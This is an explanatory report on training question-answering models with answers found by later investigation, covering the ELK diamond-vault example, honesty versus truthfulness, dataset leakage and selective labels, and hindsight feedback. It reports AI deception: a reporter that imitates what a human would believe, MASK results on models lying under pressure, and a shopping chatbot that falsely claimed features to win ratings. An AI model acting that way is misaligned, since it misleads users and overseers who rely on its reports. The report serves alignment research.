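# Training question-answering systems on answers that people established by later investigation

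## What does it mean to train a model on answers found out later?

A question-answering model is a machine-learning system that answers questions about material it is given, such as a text, a photograph or a set of measurements. Developers commonly train such models on answers that people wrote after looking at the same material. When the material misleads those people, the model learns to repeat their mistake.

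One remedy is to establish the answer later. People first record what they can observe and ask a question about it. They then gather evidence that wasn't in the record and write down the answer it supports. The model is given only the original record and the question, but it is trained on the later answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the discovery of Neptune to illustrate how a hidden fact can become observable. The planet is too faint for the naked eye, and astronomers first inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. A training example based on this discovery would pair the orbital records with a question about where the unseen planet was. The target answer would be the position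 Galle observed, not the one astronomers had calculated.

Each training example is a triple of an observation *x*, a question *q* and a recorded answer *y*. The observation is whatever people had recorded by the time they posed the question, and it is the model's only input besides the question. People established the answer later, using further evidence.

### A diamond, a camera and an appraiser

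The running example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems behave as their makers intend. The example is an imaginary SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the actuators. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose forecast footage people would approve of.

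Many of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some keep the diamond safe. Others might replace it with a copy or stop the camera from showing the room, and the footage would look just as good. So a person who sees a diamond on the screen still has reason to ask whether the diamond is really there.

The observation is the footage together with the list of actions. Someone who answers from these alone gives a *first judgment*, which here will be "yes". The original scenario from Christiano and colleagues ends with the footage. This report adds a later investigation, in which an appraiser enters the vault the next day and tests the stone. The answer she records is the *investigated answer*.

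The *ground truth* is whether the diamond was on the pedestal at the moment the question is about, and either answer can differ from it. The appraiser can be wrong if a very good copy passes her test. Her answer can also mislead if a thief swaps the diamond for glass during the night, after the footage ends. She then correctly identifies glass on Tuesday, although the diamond was on the pedestal on Monday.

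A little notation makes the relation between the two answers clearer. The essay *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes how an idealised person would answer a question. The person works out how probable each possible state of the world *s* is, given the observation, and reads the answer off those probabilities:

first judgment = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *x*))

The investigated answer comes from the same procedure with the later evidence *e* added:

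investigated answer = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *x*, *e*))

Suppose that on one night in ten a copy ends up on the pedestal, and that on camera it looks exactly like the diamond. The footage doesn't change the odds, so "yes" is the sensible first judgment. Suppose also that the appraiser's test gives the right verdict 99 times in 100, on diamonds and copies alike. A verdict of "copy" raises the probability of a copy from 10% to about 92%, and a verdict of "diamond" lowers it to about 0.1%. So the answer after investigation is still a judgment, but a much better informed one. Real people also make slips that the idealised person does not.

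### What the training rewards

Training on these triples is ordinary supervised learning. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters *θ*, so that the recorded answer becomes more probable. The quantity that it tries to make small is the loss:

L(*θ*) = −log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*, *q*)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset.

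Suppose the footage and the action lists look alike on a hundred nights. If the recorded answers are first judgments, all of them are "yes", and training pushes the model towards complete confidence in that answer. The appraiser would write "no" on about eleven of those nights, about ten times because the diamond is a copy and once because her test misjudged a real one. Trained on her answers, the model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.89, for an average loss of about 0.35. A model that gave 0.99 every time would average about 0.52. Training on investigated answers therefore makes the model uncertain in cases where the first observer was not.

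Two limits follow from the same arithmetic. First, the best probability is 0.89 rather than 0.90, because the formula includes the appraiser's verdict but has no term for the diamond itself. Second, the model still cannot distinguish the nights that ended with a copy from the others. To do that, it needs some trace of the difference in the observation, such as an odd command to an actuator that no human observer would think to connect with a theft. The later evidence affects only the target, so it can train the model to use such traces but cannot add them to the observation.

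### Two ways to answer the question

In the vault, there is good reason to expect such traces and to expect that the model has used them. If a thief tampers with the camera and the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show afterwards, its calculations must take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues propose recovering this information by adding a *reporter*, a part of the model that shares the predictor's calculations and that people train to answer questions.

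Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* translates what the model has worked out about the world into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator would find the diamond among the points and report which of these descriptions fits. The *human simulator* ignores most of what the model has worked out. It simulates how a person would reason from the footage and the actions, and gives the answer that person would give. In their phrasing, the direct translator reports what the human *should* believe and the human simulator what the human *would* believe.

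It matters which human's answer a reporter predicts. It may predict the answer of the first observer, who saw only the footage, or that of the appraiser, who tested the stone. Friedl and colleagues use the wider term "evaluation simulator" because something other than a person may check the model's answers during training.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses two worlds that produce the same camera picture to illustrate the contrast. The human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The table adds the appraiser to this comparison, on the assumption that the model has correctly worked out what happened.

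| What is on the pedestal | Direct translator | Simulator of the first observer | Simulator of the appraiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A glass copy that her test exposes | No | Yes | No |
| A copy that passes her test | No | Yes | Yes |

Investigated answers are useful for the glass copy because a reporter that imitates the first observer gets it wrong and incurs a higher loss. The better copy is a problem because the recorded answer is mistakenly "yes", which agrees with the simulator of the appraiser and not with the direct translator. A mistake of this kind pushes training towards the simulator, which, as Christiano and colleagues point out, copies the mistake.

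### Truthful and honest

This report distinguishes between "truthful" and "honest", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Evans, in *Truthful and honest AI*, calls a system truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If it instead says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest.

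Friedl and colleagues give exact definitions of truthful and honest answers. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing in question. It is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the model's own picture of the world, given what the model observes. The direct translator is honest by design, but it is truthful only where the predictor has understood the situation. If a thief deceives the predictor as well, the direct translator will honestly report that the diamond is there when it is not.

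Honesty is in one respect an easier standard than truthfulness. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, point out that making many statements without ever being wrong is extremely difficult, whereas a fully honest system may be possible. They also note that a system could trivially meet both standards by having no beliefs and saying nothing, but a useful reporter has to answer.

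Honesty is harder in another respect, because someone has to say what the model believes. Evans asks whether a language model that can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no" *knows* that the answer is "yes". This question bears closely on the vault. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it, including that some feature of the model's calculations reliably tracks the fact, and that the model does better at its main task because of that feature. A predictor that predicts the footage correctly only because it has registered the tampering would meet this description. Their argument needs only clear cases of this sort, and it would be much harder to apply to a model whose calculations nobody can interpret.

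### Where the idea comes from, and what people hope from it

The simplest plan for training a reporter is the "naive" strategy that Christiano put forward in 2021. People train the reporter only on questions they can answer reliably, and hope that it will answer harder ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a weak AI could run the vault's actuators, so that people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is obvious. The hope is somewhat plausible because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to produce right answers.

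The drawback is that every label in such a dataset is still a person's judgment of the footage and the actions, so a model that simulates that person fits the data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want cases where people looking at the footage could not tell what happened, but the trainers have "some other way of knowing what really happened". Their first proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage, since that person knows what trick they planned.

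Later investigation can serve the same purpose without anyone having to stage the deception, so it can also cover cases that nobody planned, provided that the evidence survives until someone looks. Friedl and colleagues mention this approach briefly, saying that developers may sometimes seek better access to a hidden fact to give better training feedback. They doubt that this will ever work for every fact of interest.

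People hope this kind of training will make a model's answers more accurate, especially when appearances are misleading. They also hope the answers will reflect the information the model has, including facts the investigators never discovered. Training that achieves the first goal may not achieve the second.

There is some evidence against the supposition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked language models factual questions in a neutral way and took their consistent answers as their beliefs. They then gave the models a reason to say something else. A model counted as accurate if its belief matched the facts, and as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The study did not examine training on investigated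 answers, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, but it shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest.

The benchmark also can't detect one failure that matters for the vault, because it infers a model's belief from the model's own answers to neutral questions. A reporter that always predicted the appraiser's verdict, under pressure or not, would never contradict itself and would pass as honest. The hope for accuracy is easier to test, because developers can set aside some investigated cases and count how often the model's answers match the findings. That count is weak evidence of honesty, because the direct translator and the simulator of the appraiser give the same answer wherever the appraiser and the predictor are both right.

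## How is such a dataset built?

People who build a dataset of investigated answers learn things that the model must not see, so the order of their work matters. They first save what was observable on a given day and fix the question they will ask about it. Next, they choose which cases to investigate, gather evidence, and have several investigators answer independently. Then they record each answer with the reasons for it, set aside the cases that nobody could settle, and split the rest by date into training and test sets.

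Car insurance fraud is a more ordinary example than the vault. The observation is the claim file on the day the customer submits it, and the question is whether the customer staged or invented the loss. Weeks later, an investigator might inspect the car and question witnesses, and her conclusion is the investigated answer.

### Saving the observation

An insurance claim file grows as staff work on it. An adjuster adds a note, a colleague changes the status to "referred for investigation", and the accounts department stops a payment. If the input includes any of these additions, the model can infer the outcome from them instead of from the customer's account of the damage. This *leakage* inflates test results, because a new file contains no such additions.

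The safest course is to store a dated copy of the record at the time. Builders without one must reconstruct the record, which later corrections make difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data repositories no longer hold the original figures, so a model asked to judge the company as of 2000 may be given numbers that no investor had then. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for strict reconstruction of historical data as they stood at the time, revisions included.

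Search engines are another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated January but highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which it won that October. The ranking of results can also reveal later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the search engine ranks old pages by what people later found important.

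Even a perfectly clean file doesn't help if the model has already learned the outcome from its training text, which may include reports of what happened. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes this problem for statements by the US central bank. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can use that commentary to predict that inflation will rise, instead of inferring it from a 2021 statement.

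The knowledge cutoff date that developers publish for a model is only a rough guide. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They could not confirm that this was leakage, because in October the press had already discussed a November meeting, and the model may have guessed the date. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

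Language models can be much less accurate on statements from after their cutoff dates. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) asked models without web access to rate fact-checked statements from 2020 to early 2026 on a scale from −1 (misleading) to +1 (acceptable). The average squared error rose from roughly 0.6 for statements from before the models' cutoff dates to above 0.8 for later ones. The rise also appeared for text-only statements, so the growing share of videos did not explain it.

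### Writing the question

Each question needs a single answer that investigators can check. "Was the dent there before the policy began on 1 March?" works better than "Is this claim suspicious?" because it has a factual answer rather than calling for an opinion, and it specifies the relevant date. Builders also have to write down in advance what will settle the question and how to handle borderline cases. Otherwise two investigators with the same evidence may record different answers. Vagueness remains a problem even when money depends on the answer. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.

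Questions that come from existing documents often lack context. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of statements that professional fact-checkers had examined, gives the example "we have 21 million unemployed", which nobody can check without knowing who "we" are. The people hired to label the data added such missing details from the fact-checking article.

Ideally, people write the question before anyone knows the answer. Some researchers have instead used language models to write questions from news reports, worded as if written before the event. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened, so the wording reveals that the answer is yes.

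Paleka and colleagues measured how much such wording reveals. They trained a small language model from 2021 on multiple-choice questions from the same dataset, without giving it any news articles. It reached up to 80% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it reached only 55% and 59%. Adding slightly altered questions with the opposite answer partly fixes the problem, but these questions are still oddly specific. An insurer can avoid the problem more easily by asking the same question about every file.

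### Choosing which cases to investigate

Investigations cost money, so organisations usually investigate the cases that look suspicious. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims in a year. Its staff investigate the 1,000 most suspicious and find that 300 are fraudulent, so the fraud rate in the dataset is 30%. If 2% of the other 9,000 claims are also fraudulent, nobody finds those 180 frauds. The true fraud rate is 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%.

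A model trained on the 1,000 answers will therefore tend to overestimate fraud among ordinary claims. Those answers also leave out the 180 frauds that looked innocent. These make up more than a third of all the frauds, and they are the misleading cases that the dataset is meant to cover.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe this difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so no outcome exists for those kept in jail. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a similar case, a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome becomes known only if a worker decides to follow up the call. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes that the data come from the same decision system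 that people want to improve.

The most dependable remedy is to investigate some cases at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has done this for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS groups taxpayers by income and tax credits, draws about 15,000 returns a year at random from these groups, and examines them almost line by line. Separately, it audits returns that look likely to contain errors. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) describes models trained on 71,900 of the random audits, although data from 791,900 targeted audits were also available. The smaller sample was more useful for training because it represented the whole population.

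Random investigations mostly find nothing. If the insurer picks 450 of its 9,000 ordinary claims at random, it can expect to find nine frauds and trouble 441 honest customers. Critics of the IRS's random audits likewise say that they burden taxpayers who have done nothing wrong, instead of targeting areas where cheating is already known.

The insurer must also combine the two groups correctly. It investigated every suspicious claim but only one in twenty of the others, so each ordinary claim in the sample has to stand for twenty. Reweighting does this by dividing each answer by the probability *p* that the case came up for investigation:

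estimated frauds = 300/1 + 9/0.05 = 300 + 180 = 480

The same weights can be used in training by counting the loss on each ordinary claim twenty times. Weighting makes the result noisier. Chance could easily have produced six or twelve frauds instead of nine, which would have moved the estimated fraud rate from 4.8% to 4.2% or 5.4%. Henderson and colleagues developed a compromise for the IRS that is more likely to select riskier returns but gives less risky ones some chance too. It finds about as much unpaid tax as simpler methods, and its estimates are right on average, though they vary more. When the researchers always picked the returns with the highest predicted yield, their estimates for the whole population were substantially off.

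Estimating each case's chance of investigation from the file can replace a random sample only under strong conditions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that every kind of case must have some chance of investigation, and that this is rarely realistic. If staff always approve claims below 200 dollars without investigating them, there are no answers for those claims to reweight.

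The file must also contain whatever guided the choice of which cases to investigate. Suppose 100 claim files look the same, but ten of the customers sounded evasive on the telephone. The adjuster investigates those ten and finds five frauds, and there is one more among the other 90. From the files alone, each claim appears to have had a one in ten chance of investigation, so reweighting multiplies the five frauds by ten and gives an estimate of 50, when the true number is six. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded influences leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data can still narrow some measures of error to a range. To get a single figure, one must assume that, among cases with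 the same record, the choice of which to investigate was unrelated to the outcome. The insurer could reduce the problem by saving a recording of the call in the claim file.

Other methods use patterns in the decisions that determine which outcomes become known. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict ones would have jailed, and researchers can use the outcomes of those cases to compare a model with the judges. This helps with testing, but it cannot supply an answer for a defendant whom every judge would jail. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* proposes combining the known outcomes with the decisions that experts make consistently. In its simulations, this worked best except in one situation where the method is known to fail. However, it fills the gaps with first judgments, so a mistake shared by all the experts would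 enter the dataset as an answer.

### Gathering evidence and settling the answer

The evidence has to concern the moment the question is about, as the example of the overnight theft from the vault showed. Whether it may come from after that moment depends on how people will use the dataset. Later evidence is welcome, and often better, if it affects only the target answer. Fact-checking datasets, however, usually test systems that search the web for evidence themselves, so their builders try to admit only documents from before the statement's date.

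To build AVeriTeC, for example, Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and discarded 537 duplicates and 802 that were behind a paywall or no longer online. One annotator took the central statements from each article and noted who had made them, when and where. Another broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages, and chose a provisional verdict. The options were "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence", and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which includes statements that are technically true but leave out important context.

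A third annotator then saw only the statement with its questions and answers, not the article, and gave a verdict and a written justification. This step tested whether the recorded evidence was enough to support the conclusion. When this verdict differed from the earlier one, which happened for roughly a quarter of the statements, new annotators gathered and judged the evidence again. If the verdicts still differed, the statement was excluded. The finished dataset has 4,568 statements from 50 fact-checking organisations.

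To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators repeat the work on 100 statements. They report a *free-marginal kappa*, which compares the observed share of agreement *A* with what people would achieve by picking among the four verdicts at random:

κ = (*A* − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than random picking, and 1 means full agreement. The annotators' score of 0.619 corresponds to the same verdict on about 71% of statements. Another version, Fleiss' kappa, accounts for annotators often agreeing on "refuted" by chance because it is by far the most common verdict. That score was 0.503. This is a good deal of disagreement for a dataset that people might treat as a record of the truth, although the final dataset excludes the statements on which two annotators could not agree.

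The two groups can also agree on a wrong answer. They worked from the same fact-checking articles, so if a journalist got something wrong, both might well repeat it. An insurer has the same problem if its second investigator reads the first one's report before visiting the garage. She should start from the original file and gather her own evidence.

The attempt to keep out later information only partly succeeded. Annotators used a search tool that hid pages from after the statement's date, but it relied on Google's estimates of the pages' dates. When a statement's date was unknown, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which might have appeared days later. In the development set, which researchers use to adjust their systems before the final test, about 6% of the answers came from fact-checking websites, mainly because another organisation had already checked the same statement.

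Builders should keep the evidence with each answer, along with a measure of confidence, because a label of "fraud" could rest on a confession or on an investigator's hunch. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used the Internet Archive to save every web page they relied on, so that others can examine the grounds for a verdict. VeriTaS uses a scale from −1 to +1, on which 0 means complete uncertainty.

### Cases that stay open or close late

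Some investigations never reach an answer. Dropping them is simple, but then every question in the dataset seems answerable. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded statements on which annotators kept disagreeing but retained "not enough evidence" as a separate verdict, which accounts for 9.2% of their training set. A model can learn from those examples that the evidence is sometimes insufficient.

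Open cases cause a less visible problem when one answer takes longer to establish than the other. Suppose the insurer needs one month to clear an honest customer but six months to prove fraud. It opens 100 investigations in a month, of which 70 will end with "honest" and 30 with "fraud". Three months later, it has 70 answers from that month, all of them "honest". For a month one year earlier, it has all 100 answers, including the 30 that are "fraud". A model that can tell new claims from old ones, perhaps by the cars they mention, could wrongly learn that new claims are never fraudulent.

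Advertisers face this problem when they try to predict whether a person who clicks on an advertisement will buy something. Someone who buys three weeks later counts as a "no" until then. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) states that a buyer's record is wrong exactly when less time has passed since the click than the buyer takes to buy. One remedy is to train a second model to recognise which "no" answers are premature. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) tested how often such a model ranked a premature "no" as more doubtful than a genuine one. It did so in 78% to 87% of comparisons, with worse results for longer delays.

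The insurer can avoid the difficulty by leaving out claims from the last six months, so that every investigation in the dataset has had time to end either way. The drawback is that the model learns nothing about the newest kinds of fraud.

The same asymmetry arises with questions about events. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question with a "no", whereas a "yes" could not have been confirmed before 2026. A dataset built in 2025 could therefore include this question only with the answer "no". Paleka and colleagues found that a question's inclusion revealed its answer in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

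### Splitting by date

Researchers often split a dataset into training and test cases at random. This is risky for answers established by investigation, because cases from the same period can share a cause. If one gang stages ten accidents, a random split will probably put some in each set, and the model can score well on the test by recognising the gang. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned who won an election and can therefore infer who won the winning party's primary.

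Schlichtkrull and colleagues put statements up to August 2020 into the training set, those up to the end of October 2020 into the development set, and those up to December 2021 into the test set. Splitting by date cannot remove every connection between the sets, since a long-running fraud may continue past the boundary, but it comes closer to real use, in which a model trained on old cases is applied to new ones.

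The drawback is that the world, or the fact-checkers' choice of topics, may change between the training period and the test period. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to AVeriTeC with 1,297 statements that combine text and images. In its training set, which ends in May 2023, 95.3% of the statements have the verdict "refuted". In the test set, which runs to March 2025, the share is 78.1%. A system that always answered "refuted" would therefore seem to get much worse over time, even though it had not changed.

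### From hand-made to automatic datasets

VeriTaS scales up the fact-checking approach by replacing the annotators with language models. Its pipeline started with about 398,000 published fact-checks and first removed those from publishers that did not meet professional standards. Models then extracted the text of each article, traced the original post, and rewrote the statement so it made sense on its own. At the tracing stage, the pipeline lost more than half of the remaining fact-checks because it could not retrieve the original post.

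Four language models then read each remaining fact-check and rated the statement. The pipeline averaged the ratings and discarded the statement if they differed too widely. The result is 25,000 statements, 1,000 for each quarter from 2020 to early 2026, with more to follow every quarter. The cost was about 660 dollars per quarter in fees for commercial models, plus computing time for one model that Rothermel and colleagues ran themselves.

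| Dataset | Statements | Latest statements | Who assigned the verdicts | Check on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 4,568 | December 2021 | Annotators | κ = 0.619 between two groups on 100 statements |
| AVerImaTeC | 1,297 | March 2025 | Annotators | Annotators redid 9% to 16% of each part |
| VeriTaS | 25,000 | Early 2026 | Four language models | 97.5% match with people on 204 statements |

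The 97.5% figure and the much lower agreement in AVeriTeC measure different things. Rothermel and colleagues compared automatic ratings with human ratings and sorted both into only three categories. The comparison shows that the models interpret a fact-checker's article much as people do, but it does not test whether the fact-checker was right.

All three datasets suffer from selective labels, because journalists prefer to check statements that they suspect are false. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks behind VeriTaS concerned statements that were acceptable as they stood. To balance the dataset, Rothermel and colleagues had language models rewrite misleading statements to agree with the fact-check, and these corrected versions make up about half of the dataset. The true statements are therefore written by a model, and Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that some sound unnatural and might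 be recognizable as rewrites. Investigating a random sample of ordinary statements would avoid this, but would require many hours of confirming things that nobody doubted.

### How often are the recorded answers wrong?

Audits of exam-style question sets give some idea of how many errors careful people leave. Experts write the questions and answers together, and auditors later investigate what they wrote.

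*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions for testing AI systems. The audit rejected 98 of them, and attributed 86 of these cases (about 43% of the questions audited) to errors in the benchmark, 8 to the model under test and 4 to the grading. Without the 86, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. The same work found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter physics. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, cites a July 2025 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. The corrected edition keeps disputed questions in a separate set.

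These rates probably don't apply to insurance claims or fact-checks. The exam was meant to test the edge of expert knowledge, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Simpler questions seem to have lower error rates. Paleka and colleagues cite 1% to 5% for a system that automatically looked up the outcomes of news events.

Requiring people to explain their answers exposes some errors. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, had to write full solutions, and in several cases this revealed a mistake in their own question. The other contributors could then read all the questions and solutions, and a language model reviewed each one. Finally, the original authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved.

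Auditing an answer key takes much less work if people review only the questions that models appear to get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes how people checked several statistics exams by reviewing only the questions on which at most one model's answer matched the official key. They found two wrong answers in the key of a 28-question exam. But this method has the same weakness as investigating only suspicious claims. If the key contains a mistake that the models also make, the models will appear to be right, and nobody will review the question.

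A sample that doesn't depend on the models' answers avoids that weakness. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict what a given character would do, drew two questions from each combination of character and stage of life, for a total of 176. Three experts who had not helped build the test answered them without seeing the key, and all three agreed with it on 157. A fourth expert, who did see the key, then approved the remaining 19 without changes. These are questions of judgment rather than fact, and someone who has seen the recorded answer may be too ready to accept it. An insurer could use the stricter check, the one made without the key, by sending a new investigator to a random selection of closed cases without telling her how they ended.

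## Do answers found later train better models than first judgments?

Anyone who pays for investigations will want to know whether the answers they produce train a better model than first judgments would. The cleanest experiment would train two copies of a model on the same cases, one with each set of answers. A hospital, for example, could train one copy of an image-reading model on radiologists' readings of a set of scans and the other on what biopsies and years of follow-up revealed about the same patients, then see which does better on new patients.

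Most research on later answers compares a model trained on them only with the same model before that training. This can show that a model learns something from later answers, but not that it would have learned less from first judgments. The later answers also come from different sources, including people's research, real events and, in the study closest to the hospital's experiment, a simulation.

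### Rating advice after the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that give shopping advice. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the chatbot's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating is usually a first judgment, given at the end of the conversation before anyone has acted on the advice. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by raising the customer's hopes. *RLHS* instead tried *hindsight feedback*, in which the rater first sees how the purchase turned out.

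Each of their scenarios offers three products, such as televisions, with a price and eight features each. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and then buys one of the products or none. Liang and colleagues measured how useful the advice was by what the customer bought:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
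- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays 1,500 dollars when a suitable television was available for 900 scores 0.6.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated what happened after each purchase, and gave the feedback, and no people took part in the training. With *partial hindsight*, the rater learned only a limited amount about the outcome, as a real customer would. With full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call "oracle" hindsight, the rater had all the information.

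A small chatbot trained on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average usefulness was −0.71, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Training the same chatbot with partial hindsight lowered its rating to 0.41 and raised its usefulness to 0.18. With full hindsight, ratings and usefulness agreed.

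In one example, none of the three products had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with partial hindsight told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot's ability to change what the customer expects after the conversation, since immediate ratings depend on those expectations. A hindsight rating depends on an outcome simulated without using the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating does not raise the rating. By this argument, even a crude simulation should help. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, it was less accurate than the large one, but usefulness still reached 0.12.

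They also work out how long a rater would have to wait. Suppose that the benefits of a purchase arrive step by step, that each step counts for a fraction *γ* of the one before, and that *R* is the difference between the best and worst possible result of one step. If the rater has seen *N* steps, a comparison between two ways of advising customers differs from the comparison over all time by at most

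*γ*<sup>*N*+1</sup> × *R* / (1 − *γ*)

With *γ* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the limit is 9 when *N* is 0, about 1.1 after 20 steps, and about 0.05 after 50. A rater who has owned a television for a week can therefore still be badly wrong about it if its faults appear in the third year.

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots by showing 200 people replies that the chatbots had generated in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

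| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot.

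The training also changed answers to questions unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements, the model got 57% of the question-answering items right before training, 50% after training with immediate feedback and 58% after training with partial hindsight. On a second set of tests for false statements, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight.

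This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the setting favours hindsight. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact that the simulation could get right, while real outcomes are often slower and harder to interpret. The chatbot can also influence whether there is an outcome to see. In the test with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked a customer out of a good purchase would not get a bad rating for it, much as an insurer never learns of frauds it did not investigate.

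### Quick and researched judgments from the same people

In the shopping study, a simulation supplied the later answer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected both first and later answers from people. Their main concern was cost. A large dataset of careful judgments is unaffordable if each one takes hours, so they hoped to train models on many quick judgments and a few slow ones.

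The study used two tasks. In one, volunteers judged statements by US politicians and journalists. They had 30 seconds to say how likely a statement was to be true, then another 90 seconds to revise their answer, and finally another six minutes. They could search the web. In the other task, they judged claims about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, within about four minutes and without looking anything up. Only the political task produced investigated answers in this report's sense, because the extra time in the quantity task allowed more thought but no new evidence.

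In the political task, 594 people made 7,974 judgments of 1,769 statements, and in the estimation task, 619 people made 18,577 judgments of 2,379 questions. Evans and colleagues then trained several models to predict a given person's slow judgment and measured the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave.

On the political statements, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.137. The best model reduced this only to 0.123, by pooling people's judgments of the same statement. It did not use the statement's wording or the person's identity, so it could not have made a prediction about a statement that nobody had judged yet.

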